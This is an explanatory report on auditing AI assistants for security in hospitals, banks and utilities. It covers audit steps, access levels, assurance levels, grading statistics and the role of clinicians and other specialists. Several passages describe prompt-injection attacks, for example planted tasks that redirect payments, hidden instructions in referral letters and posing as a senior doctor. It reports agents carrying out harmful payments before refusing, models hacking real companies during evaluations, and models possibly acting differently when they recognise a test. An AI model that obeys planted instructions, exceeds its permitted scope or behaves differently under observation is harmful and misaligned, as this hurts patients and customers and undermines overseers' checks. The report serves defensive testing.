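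Later researchers have reused the benchmark without always reporting both measures. *The Model Knows Better* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-agent medical systems, reuses the 582 document attacks and reports the share of answers graded 2 or higher. A hospital that wanted to know about severe harm would also need the share graded 3 or higher.

### Finance

Criminals who attack a bank's AI assistant usually want it to move money, or to overlook money they have already moved. The second kind of attack is harder to test for. Banks have to watch for money laundering, in which criminals make the proceeds of crime look legitimate. Suppose a bank's software flags a customer, and an assistant reads the customer's transactions and documents and recommends whether to close the case or pass it to an investigator.

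A money launderer writes the payment descriptions and supplies the invoices that the assistant reviews. If the invoices show a trade in used tractors at four times the market price, an investigator might notice the price, but the assistant may accept the explanation and recommend closing the case. A general test would find nothing wrong, because the assistant hasn't leaked data or made a payment, and its summary matches the documents.

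Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured attacks on agents that handle money in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built simulated copies of more than 50 common services, including PayPal and the share-trading app Robinhood, and grouped their tests into 14 domains. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against a practice agent, such as one running GPT-5.1. The team then replayed a selection of the successful attacks against eight other agents, and software checked the simulated accounts for effects such as an unauthorised payment.

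The table gives success rates for indirect attacks, which someone other than the user has planted. Each agent is a model plus the software that connects it to its tools.

| Agent software and model | Finance | Medical | All 14 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 19.1% | 17.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 48.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 62.1% | 28.5% |
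| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 47.2% | 46.7% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 65.9% | 41.7% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 49.1% | 55.7% |

An overall score is a poor guide to any one sector. Attacks on Claude Code had the second-lowest overall success rate, but they succeeded about seven times as often in the medical tests as in the financial ones. A bank might reasonably choose it over the Gemini agent, but a hospital would find the two almost equally vulnerable. The software around the model also matters. Financial attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 40.4 per cent of the time in one set of software and 26.2 per cent in another.

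Simple tests would have missed most of these vulnerabilities. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the malicious goals openly, almost all of them refused. The attacks worked because each step looked like routine office work. In one example, the attacker planted several tasks in different places, including one to change the user's emergency contact to the attacker and another to send that contact a deposit.

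Testers have to check what an agent did as well as read its final reply. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out the harmful action first and refused afterwards. With a payment agent, the tester has to check the account, because someone who read only the refusal would record a pass even though the money had already gone.

A bank also has to guard against attacks by its own customers. When the attacker was the user, success rates in finance ranged from 5.5 per cent for Claude Code to 68.0 per cent for the DeepSeek agent. Even at Claude Code's rate, a fraudster who made ten independent attempts would have about a 43 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

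The success rates are for attacks that the team selected because they had worked on another agent, so a randomly chosen attack would probably succeed less often. The selection may also have raised the success rates against agents similar to that one. Some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, which sells AI security products. The financial services that Chen and colleagues copied are mainly for payments, trading and market news, so the money-laundering assistant is largely untested.

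### Utilities and industrial control

Water companies and power stations use operational technology, meaning the computers and equipment that monitor and control physical machinery. An attacker may want to cut off water or power, or to demand a ransom, while a contractor may only want to hide poor work.

Suppose a water company uses an AI assistant to read alarms and maintenance reports and suggest which alarm a repair crew should visit first. A contractor who skipped an inspection writes in a report that the pressure sensor has been reading too high since its last service. Two weeks later, the pressure really does rise. The assistant finds the report, treats the alarm as a sensor fault and puts it at the bottom of the list. By the time the crew arrives, a main has burst. The contractor didn't intend this, but a saboteur could cause the same failure deliberately by writing the same sentence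 in a report.

This assistant would probably pass a test of factual accuracy, because its explanation agrees with the report it cites, even though the report is false. It would also pass a test for unauthorised actions, since it only put a list in order. A plant engineer would know to compare the reading with the next sensor along the pipe, and might ask why the assistant doesn't.

Timing also makes these failures hard to find. An agent that takes the right action an hour late may still get full marks in an office test, but in a plant that delay alone can be a failure. A test that presents one alarm at a time won't show that the assistant pushes the important one off the screen when 200 arrive together.

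The danger is greater if the assistant can change settings itself, because a wrong change can then take effect without anyone reviewing it. Many plants have relief valves and automatic shutdowns that work without AI. An auditor should find out whether the assistant, or anyone acting on its advice, can disable them.

This example is based on reasoning rather than measurement. None of Chen and colleagues' 14 domains covers energy, water or industrial control, and OpenAI's card for Astra treats utilities only as possible targets of an attack. The nearest evidence comes from medicine, where Zhou and colleagues found that false thresholds and reference values changed 60.9 per cent of correct answers. Plants also depend on thresholds, so the same weakness may well exist there, but a water company can't use the medical figure to estimate how often it would occur.

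The 14 domains also leave out benefits offices. Law is covered, although it is absent from developers' own reports. Across the eight agents, indirect attacks on legal tasks succeeded between 26.6 and 76.6 per cent of the time, and for six of the agents the rate was higher than in finance.

### Laboratory attacks and real ones

All these measurements come from simulations, and none of the studies records a real patient being harmed or a bank customer losing money. Chen and colleagues say that real attackers have manipulated agents into leaking access keys, deleting data and making unauthorised transactions, but their summary doesn't link any of these incidents to a hospital, bank or utility.

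Laboratory rates can overstate the danger of a deployed system because they often leave out the steps before and after the model responds. In the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, the model always receives the false document. In a hospital, the search might never fetch it, or a nurse might catch the bad advice. Suppose the search fetches a false document for one relevant question in five, and nurses miss three harmful answers in ten. Llama's 37.5 per cent rate of severe harm would then fall to about 2 per cent (0.375 × 0.2 × 0.3). Lee, Jun and colleagues also had no clinician checking the chatbot's advice, but a patient using one at home wouldn't either.

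The rates can also be too low, because a researcher typically runs a fixed set of attacks, while a criminal can keep changing an attack until it works.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that these attacks aren't happening. A stolen payment shows up on a statement, but a patient who waited too long because of a false letter looks much like any other patient who waited too long. To discover the attack, the hospital would have to keep the original letter and the assistant's summary, and someone would need a reason to compare them.

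## How an external security audit is carried out

Suppose the hospital asks an outside firm to audit the referral assistant before every department starts using it. The audit has eight steps, although auditors often go back a step when a result surprises them.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Agree scope and criteria | The vendor's claims and the hospital's plans for the assistant | A signed list of what the auditor will examine and what counts as a failure |
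| Write the threat model | A walk through the referral process; past incidents | A ranked list of attackers, aims, routes and harms |
| Obtain access | The questions the auditor has to answer | Accounts, logs, documents, interviews and a test copy |
| Build tests | The threat model, sample letters and invented patients | Test letters and written rules for using them |
| Run tests | The letters and the test copy | Summaries, logs and a record of every setting |
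| Grade results | The summaries, the logs and a marking guide | A verdict on each test and an estimate of the grader's errors |
| Rate severity | Confirmed failures | A ranked list of vulnerabilities |
| Report | All of the above | A full report for the vendor and the hospital, often with a shorter public version |

### Scope, criteria and threat model

The auditor first needs claims that are precise enough for a test to disprove, which "the assistant is secure" is not. The hospital and the vendor might agree on these:

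- The assistant cannot change the waiting list until a nurse approves the urgency.
- The assistant never puts one patient's information into another patient's summary.
- Hidden instructions change the suggested urgency in fewer than 1 per cent of test letters.

A single counterexample would disprove the claim about the waiting list or the one about patient information, but to check the claim about hidden instructions, the auditor has to count failures. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise a vendor whose product fails in 3 per cent of letters can argue that 3 per cent is a reasonable limit.

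This step can fail when the scope is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from a sound examination of one part. For example, the vendor might offer its standard product for testing while the hospital is buying a version that can also cancel appointments. Or the auditor might test a copy with a strict input filter, and the vendor might later relax the filter because it blocked too many real letters.

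The scope also depends on what the outsider is there to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, gives three functions:

- Confirmation: the outsider checks the developer's own tests by repeating them, reviewing their design or examining whether the conclusions follow.
- Robustness: the outsider tests the developer's claims with different methods, including attacks.
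- Supplementation: the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

The choice matters as much for the namesake search as for the dangers the Forum had in mind, such as biological weapons. An auditor who repeated the vendor's tests on the vendor's invented patients would get the same clean result, because those patients include no namesakes. A review of the test design might reveal this gap, and an independent test with realistic records probably would. A nurse who helps the vendor write better test letters usefully supplements its work but doesn't give the hospital an independent judgement.

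To write the threat model, the auditor follows a letter from the hospital's inbox to the waiting list and notes who could alter what along the way. The list of possible attackers might include a patient who edits a letter, an impostor who poses as a clinic, and a dishonest employee of the vendor, who could change the assistant's instructions for every hospital at once. For each attacker, the auditor writes down the likely harm and a test that would reveal it, then ranks the list to decide how to spend the available days.

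A threat model usually fails by leaving something out. The auditor can reduce this risk by having a specialist from the sector, such as a triage nurse, correct the list of threats, though choosing and preparing such specialists is a separate task.

### What each kind of access shows

Researchers usually describe an auditor's access with terms such as "black-box" and "white-box". Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results.

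"Grey-box" access has two meanings, so an audit contract should specify which one applies. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for what a company typically has when it deploys someone else's model: logs, system prompts, document stores and records of what the tools did. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses it for limited access to the model's internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. In a medical system, an auditor who received only these probabilities wouldn't know which patient's record a search had retrieved.

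| Access | What the auditor can conclude about the assistant | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries | Particular letters cause failures | Why they do, and which other letters would |
| Logs and tool records | Which records the search fetched, and whether the waiting list changed before a nurse approved | Anything the system didn't log |
| Configuration | What a misled model could reach, and whether the test copy matches the live system | Whether staff work as the settings assume |
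| Model internals | How close the model comes to failing on a given letter | Faults in the hospital's records and routines |
| Documents and staff interviews | Whether people follow the written procedure | What people forget or conceal |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside queries alone can't give high confidence, because no sample can cover the vast number of possible inputs. Access to word probabilities helps a little. Suppose an assistant rates the urgency of each letter in one word, and its model gives "routine" a probability of 0.2 per cent for a letter that describes an emergency. An auditor who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, instead of having to submit the letter about 500 times to expect a single failure, but the figure applies only to that letter.

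Staff interviews can overturn a conclusion the auditor drew from the settings. The configuration might show that the waiting list changes only after a nurse clicks "approve". The nurses might explain that on busy days they select 20 summaries and approve them all with one click. In that case, nobody is checking the urgency, even though the software works as the vendor claims.

No single organisation can grant all this access, because the model developer, the vendor and the hospital each control different parts of the assistant. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders and users often see behaviour that never appears in controlled tests. The hospital's power to insist on access is greatest before it signs the purchase contract. If it runs a model with published weights on its own computers, as Yuksel's hospital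 did, it can let the auditor examine the weights without asking the developer.

Vendors have some good reasons to limit access, since weights and system prompts are valuable and logs contain patients' details. An auditor can read logs on the hospital's premises, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* describes an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues say the company under audit, in turn, should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then adjust its product to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

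### Building and running the tests

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. It covers automated tests of models and leaves out red teaming, but much of it applies to the referral assistant. Evaluators should start by defining exactly what they want to measure. "Vulnerability to hidden instructions" is too vague, but an auditor can measure how often one hidden sentence changes the urgency the assistant suggests.

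The next step in the guidance is for evaluators to look for suitable public tests and write down what each one measures. A public medical test might help the auditor compare models, although a model trained on the questions may score higher than it should. No public test will include this hospital's referral rules, so the auditor also has to write new letters.

Writing the letters in pairs that are identical except for the hidden sentence helps the auditor isolate the attack's effect. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the urgency assigned to some letters will change without any attack. If the urgency changes in 5 per cent of the attacked letters, and in 2 per cent of the clean ones when the auditor submits them a second time, the attack accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

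The auditor needs both a fixed set of letters and a period of free attack. The fixed set produces a rate that the hospital can compare with the rate for the next version. In the free attack, testers change their approach in response to the results. For example, if a hidden command fails, a tester might rewrite it as an update to the referral rules and find that the urgency changes. The tester then checks what else the attack can alter, such as the copy that goes back to the clinic, and saves the simplest letter that works so the vendor can reproduce the result. Brundage and colleagues call this loosely structured work essential for finding new vulnerabilities.

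Test runs can fail for ordinary reasons, such as the vendor updating the model partway through, so that the earlier results apply only to the old version. The auditor should therefore record the version and settings for every run. Tests of whole systems also have more sources of variation than tests of models, as Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. An auditor can at least avoid obvious clues, such as 300 patients with the same address.

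### Grading, severity and the report

A simple program can check whether the urgency changed, but judging whether a summary has left out an important word takes clinical knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare automated grades with human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour what a machine can easily score.

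Grading errors can change the verdict. Suppose an AI judge reads 1,000 summaries and flags nine as harmful, just under an agreed limit of 1 per cent. Nurses check the nine and find one false alarm, which leaves eight. They also grade a separate sample and find that the judge catches only three in four harmful summaries. The true number is probably nearer 11 (8 ÷ 0.75), which is over the limit. With numbers this small, chance could also put the result on either side of the limit, so the auditor should report the uncertainty as well as the verdict.

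The auditor can rate a vulnerability's severity by asking how much harm it could cause, how easily the attackers in the threat model could exploit it, and whether anyone would notice in time. A trick that makes the assistant reveal its instructions might work every time but matter little if the instructions contain no secrets. The namesake search fails for very few patients but still deserves a high rating, because an attacker needs only a plausible letter to exploit it and the nurse may have no reason to suspect anything.

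The vendor will sometimes dispute a rating, and it may be right, for instance if an attack works only because of a setting in the test copy. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors but no control over the conclusions. If they still disagree, the auditor can print the vendor's objection next to the rating.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A useful conclusion might be that version 4.2 of the assistant, with the hospital's current filter settings, kept the right urgency in all 300 letters with hidden text. A report that said only that the assistant passed would leave out the details the hospital needs after the next update. The report should also list any access the auditor requested but didn't get, and the changes that would make its findings out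 of date.

### How much assurance an audit gives

A two-week test through a vendor's public interface and a six-month investigation with full access to its records could both end in a report of no serious problems. To help readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. They also gave cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

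| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several model versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals; samples of logs; staff interviews; repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Expected by early to mid-2026, with investment |
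| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

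Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, but considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At least one company has since expanded access. NPR reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement to give evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access similar to its own employees'.

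The levels were not designed for a company with 15 employees that sells a referral assistant. Such a company trains no large models, so an auditor has no secret training runs to look for or computing power to account for. The company probably can't give an auditor access to the model's internals, because it rents the model from someone else. Even the lowest cost estimate for AAL-1 might exceed what the company earns from the hospital in a year.

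Several AAL-2 methods would still suit the small vendor. An auditor can repeat a sample of the vendor's tests, switch off each filter in turn, confirm that the test copy matches the live product, and compare written procedures with what employees describe. These checks might even be easier, because the vendor has one product and the auditor could interview everyone who works on it. The most useful idea to borrow is that auditors should state in the report what they took on trust. For example, the auditor may have no way to check the vendor's claim that it deletes letters after 30 days.

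### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor sends 300 ordinary referral letters through the assistant, and no summary contains another patient's information. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

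(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an auditor runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the auditor would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A hospital that handles 100,000 letters could still send out 1,000 summaries with the wrong patient's information. The actual number may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to establish that. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

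The tests also have to be independent and the grading accurate. If the auditor made the 300 letters by changing the names in 30 originals, and all versions of an original produce the same result, the test covers only 30 cases and the bound is about 10 per cent. If the 300 letters are independent but the grader catches only three in four failures, the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

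Even a correct bound is little help in predicting how often an attacker would succeed, because it applies only to letters like those in the test. Hardly any of 300 ordinary letters will concern a patient who shares a name with another, so the assistant's failure rate could stay well below 1 per cent in normal use. An attacker who chooses to write about such a patient could still succeed every time.

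Hidden instructions raise the same problem. If one wording in 2,000 reliably changes the urgency, a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings would miss it about 86 per cent of the time, but an attacker can keep trying. An attacker posing as a clinic can also use the summary returned after each letter to improve the next one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that even expert testers may miss new methods, and that attackers might discover the most dangerous ones only after release.

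An auditor can report failed attacks as evidence of how well the system resists attackers. For example, the report might say that two skilled testers spent six days on the assistant with full knowledge of its filters. That is better evidence than a count of random test letters, although a more patient attacker might still succeed. The auditor can also look for limits that don't depend on the model. If the waiting-list software rejects every change that a nurse hasn't approved, no wording in a letter can get round that check unless the check itself has a bug. The auditor can test this by reading the code and trying to break the check, which usually gives a firmer answer than thousands of test letters.

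### When the test itself does harm

An audit can harm people who never agreed to take part. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems while Irregular, the security lab that also tested Astra, was measuring their hacking skills. The test set-up had mistakenly given the models internet access. Gold reported one such case for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes another involving a Google model. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the rate of such incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

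The referral assistant is unlikely to hack anyone, but a careless test could send an invented diagnosis to a real clinic or give away a real patient's appointment. The audit contract should therefore include some safeguards:

- Everyone whose systems the tests will touch gives written permission, including the model developer and any cloud company.
- The contract lists the systems that testers may and may not attack, and testers give the same list to any AI agent they use. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says clear limits of this kind would probably have kept its model off the internet.
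- The vendor and the auditor both check every connection out of the test copy before work starts. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the models could reach the internet.
- Testers check before each run that their invented clinics, email addresses and phone numbers don't belong to anyone. Irregular recommends repeating such checks because new websites appear all the time. One of its fictional companies turned out to share its name with a real website.
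- A named person watches the logs during the test and can stop it. Irregular warns that this is difficult in hacking tests, where permitted attacks look much like forbidden ones.
- The parties agree in advance which transcripts and logs they will share if something goes wrong.

The contract also needs to settle who pays for any damage, who notifies the people affected, the regulator and the public, and how quickly. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that legal liability and disclosure standards remained unsettled after the incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told four AI companies about the problem in late July, and that they announced it separately over the following weeks. Google, the last of the four, said it had no need to announce its case because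 its safety checks had worked, according to *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026). A hospital whose test letters had reached a real clinic would want a notification deadline in the contract, because the clinic might act on a false diagnosis the same day.

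## How sector specialists take part in testing

A triage nurse can help audit the referral assistant without knowing how to attack software. Auditors pair the nurse with a security tester because the nurse is better at imagining and recognising failures, and the tester is better at triggering them.

### What specialists do at each stage

| Stage | Triage nurse, for a referral assistant | Fraud investigator, for a bank's assistant | Security tester, for either |
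|---|---|---|---|
| Propose scenarios | Points out that two patients can share a name and birth date | Describes how money launderers explain odd prices | Works out how an outsider could exploit this |
| Supply realistic data | Writes letters with the usual abbreviations and gaps | Writes invoices and payment descriptions | Builds the test copy and hides the attacks |
| Grade outputs | Notices that a summary has lost the word "sudden" | Spots a case that the assistant should not have closed | Checks the logs for what the assistant did |
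| Rate severity | Judges how long a patient would wait and whether anyone would notice | Estimates how much money could move before a review | Estimates how easily an attacker could repeat the attack |

The most useful specialist is someone who does the work the assistant will do. A consultant knows more medicine than a triage nurse but may not have sorted referral letters for years, and a medical secretary may know best where copies are sent. The auditor might need a few hours from each of them.

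Specialists also need preparation. The auditor can show them a few successful attacks, agree on a written marking guide with them, and have everyone grade the same practice summaries. During the real grading, they shouldn't know which letters contain an attack, because people look harder for an error when they expect one.

*The PIEE Cycle* (Trabilsy, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that clinicians can follow without a background in AI. Clinicians first choose a task, such as deciding how urgently a baby with a fever needs care, and identify its dangers. They then write test prompts, run them and score the answers. In one type of attack, the tester poses as a senior doctor and presses the model to accept an unsafe decision. A junior doctor would know how to make such an order sound genuine. Trabilsy and colleagues published the procedure as a proposal, before they had finished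 validating it.

### A red-teaming event at Stanford

*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an event that brought together 80 clinicians, students, engineers and other technical professionals. Each table had at least one clinician and one computer scientist. The clinicians contributed medical cases, some of them ethically difficult, and the technical participants showed how to phrase requests that would test the model's limits. The organisers also supplied invented medical notes, so nobody had to write a patient's history from scratch.

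One of the prompts shows why the pairing helps. When asked directly, the models said it was unacceptable to leave medical information in a public place. But when a user asked for a letter telling a man he had brain cancer, to be left in his office lobby, GPT-4.0 wrote it. To find this failure, a tester has to know both what medical privacy requires and that an indirect request may not trigger a model's warnings.

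The participants produced 376 prompts, and the researchers ran each one on four versions of ChatGPT. Reviewers judged 303 of the 1,504 responses (20.1 per cent) to be inappropriate, meaning unsafe, inaccurate, biased or in breach of privacy. GPT-4.0 gave the fewest inappropriate responses (62) and GPT-3.5 gave the most (97). All four versions are now obsolete, so the prompts and the method are more useful than the rates.

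About half of the inappropriate responses contained factual errors, and many were hard to spot. One response included the claim that a patient had never been pregnant, although her notes listed a caesarean section. Another cited three real references, but none supported its advice.

Six medical students graded the responses. Two read each response, and a third settled any disagreement. The students probably knew more medicine than most security testers but less than the doctors they were standing in for.

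The event had no comparison group of computer scientists working alone, so we can't tell how many of the 303 failures would have been missed without the clinicians. Participants also looked for flaws more than for vulnerabilities, because the organisers asked them to leave out hostile commands that nobody would use in real medical care.

Chang, Farah and colleagues also found 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered well but that a newer version answered badly. These make up 29 per cent of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 answered well. Their abstract mistakenly gives this share as 21.5 per cent, which is the share of all 376 prompts.

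The 29 per cent figure suggests that a good answer from the old version is little guarantee of a good answer from the next. But even 29 per cent doesn't show that the newer versions had got worse. If two versions fail on 16 and 18 per cent of prompts, and their failures are unrelated, about 31 per cent of prompts will make at least one of them fail.

### Whether a realistic test can include deception

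Researchers often test medical AI without a specialist in the relevant field. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well language models cope with misleading or hostile medical inputs. Experts took part in 19 of them (58 per cent), and 11 of the 33 (33 per cent) used scenarios a clinician might plausibly meet.

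In ten of the 19 studies in the table, experts helped only with the design. In one they only assessed the results, and in eight they did both. In the worked example of the four steps of discovery, a specialist who did only one of these jobs added much less than one who did both.

Studies that involved experts used plausible scenarios more often (8 of 19) than studies that did not (3 of 14). With so few studies, that gap could be due to chance. More than half of the expert studies still failed the plausibility test, mainly because of how Chang, Hsieh and colleagues define plausibility.

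They count a test as implausible if it relies on deceptive intent that, in their view, would not arise in real clinical interactions, although attackers do use deception. Of the 19 studies they classed as wholly implausible, 15 failed for this reason, including the one using cancer images with hidden instructions and an early version of the experiment that made chatbots recommend thalidomide.

The rule can classify the same sentence in two ways. Suppose a letter wrongly says that a patient has lost 12 kilograms. The review's rules would allow the test as plausible if the patient misremembered, but would count the letter as intentional misrepresentation if the patient lied to move up the list. The assistant receives the same text in both cases, and the nurse sees the same summary.

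Chang, Hsieh and colleagues reasonably want to find out how models perform when clinicians use them normally, and they say that hostile and realistic tests complement each other. A security auditor should share their concern for realism but apply it to what an attacker would do. The triage nurse can say whether such a letter could reach the hospital, whether a colleague would find it odd, and who would gain from sending it. An attack that passes this check is realistic even though no honest clinician would write the letter.

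### When specialists disagree

Two competent specialists can read the same summary and disagree about whether it is safe. Much of the evidence on this comes from HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 invented health conversations, each with a rubric listing criteria a good answer should meet and errors it should avoid.

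Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of physicians' judgements of whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts, so the disagreement was not caused by a few unusually strict or lenient graders.

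Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 per cent where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed at about the same rate, 13.4 per cent. An auditor can therefore reduce disagreement by giving nurses the whole record and the referral rules, but most of it will remain, because missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

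The auditor also needs a way to settle split verdicts. In 94 per cent of the HealthBench cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The third reviewer at Stanford solved this problem.

The wording of the question put to specialists also matters. For *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models insert single errors into medical answers, then asked 12 clinical reviewers, including medical students, whether each error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers looked at each of 117 altered answers. Both always said yes for wrong doses, wrong thresholds and advice to wait when the patient needed care, but they agreed on only two of the nine answers with invented evidence. In one case where they disagreed, a false citation supported a correct figure on hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought it wouldn't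 change the patient's care, while a doctor thought the patient might consent because of it.

The reviewers also agreed on only four of nine answers that exaggerated how urgent a case was. An unnecessary urgent appointment may do little harm to the patient who gets it, but it can push back a sicker patient on a hospital waiting list. An auditor of the referral assistant should therefore ask the nurse about the effect on other patients as well as on the one in the letter.

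### Checking an AI judge against a nurse

An AI judge, meaning a language model that grades another system's outputs, can read thousands of summaries in a night. When the auditor checks its verdicts against a specialist's, a simple rate of agreement can mislead if most summaries are safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own total for each verdict but assigned the verdicts to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

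Suppose a nurse and an AI judge grade the same 100 summaries:

| | Judge says harmful | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse says harmful | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Nurse says safe | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 85 summaries. By chance, they would both say "harmful" 2.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.10) and both say "safe" 67.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.90), for a total chance agreement of 70 per cent. So κ = (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5.

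The judge agreed with the nurse on 85 per cent of the summaries, but it missed 15 of the 25 that the nurse considered harmful. A judge that labelled every summary safe would still agree with the nurse 75 per cent of the time, and its kappa would be 0.

Kappa can understate agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict, because chance agreement is then high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For nine of the error types that Farrow and colleagues tested, the reviewers agreed 84 per cent of the time, but a version of kappa designed for changing pairs of graders was only 0.29. The auditor should publish the full table as well as kappa, because the table shows how many harmful summaries the judge missed.

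Published comparisons are fairly favourable to AI judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1, the judge for HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, AI judges and a panel of physicians graded the same answers. Their agreement was about 0.8 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa but more reliable when most verdicts fall into one category.

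Some judges are stricter than others. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5.1 with one that its researchers had aligned with physicians' verdicts. The GPT-5.1 judge marked fewer criteria as met for every model, but ranked the models in broadly the same order. The choice of judge may therefore matter little to a hospital that only wants to choose between two products. But if a hospital's contract says that no more than 1 per cent of summaries may be harmful, a change of judge could turn a pass into a failure.

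### Errors that the marking guide leaves out

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still miss a dangerous error that no criterion mentions. Farrow and colleagues used the rubric that came with each medical question to score an answer before and after inserting an error into it. The most common result was that both versions received the same score.

They then measured how often the original scored higher than the altered version, counting a tie as half. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, and one that didn't distinguish between the two would get 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599. The rubrics of the later HealthBench Professional did hardly better than chance. They have about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

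Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians had all agreed that they were important. A physician who writes a rubric can list the right advice but can't foresee every wrong number. The errors in this experiment were artificial, and nobody had verified that the original answers were correct, so the exact scores may not apply to natural mistakes. The problem could be worse for security, because an attacker who knows the rubric can choose an error that it doesn't cover.

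Checking facts against outside sources helps find errors, but it also adds to specialists' work. The researchers took 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally and had software search the web for evidence on each claim. The software caught about 78 per cent of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55 per cent of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been right, but a nurse would still have to check them all.

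### Experts hired by the developer

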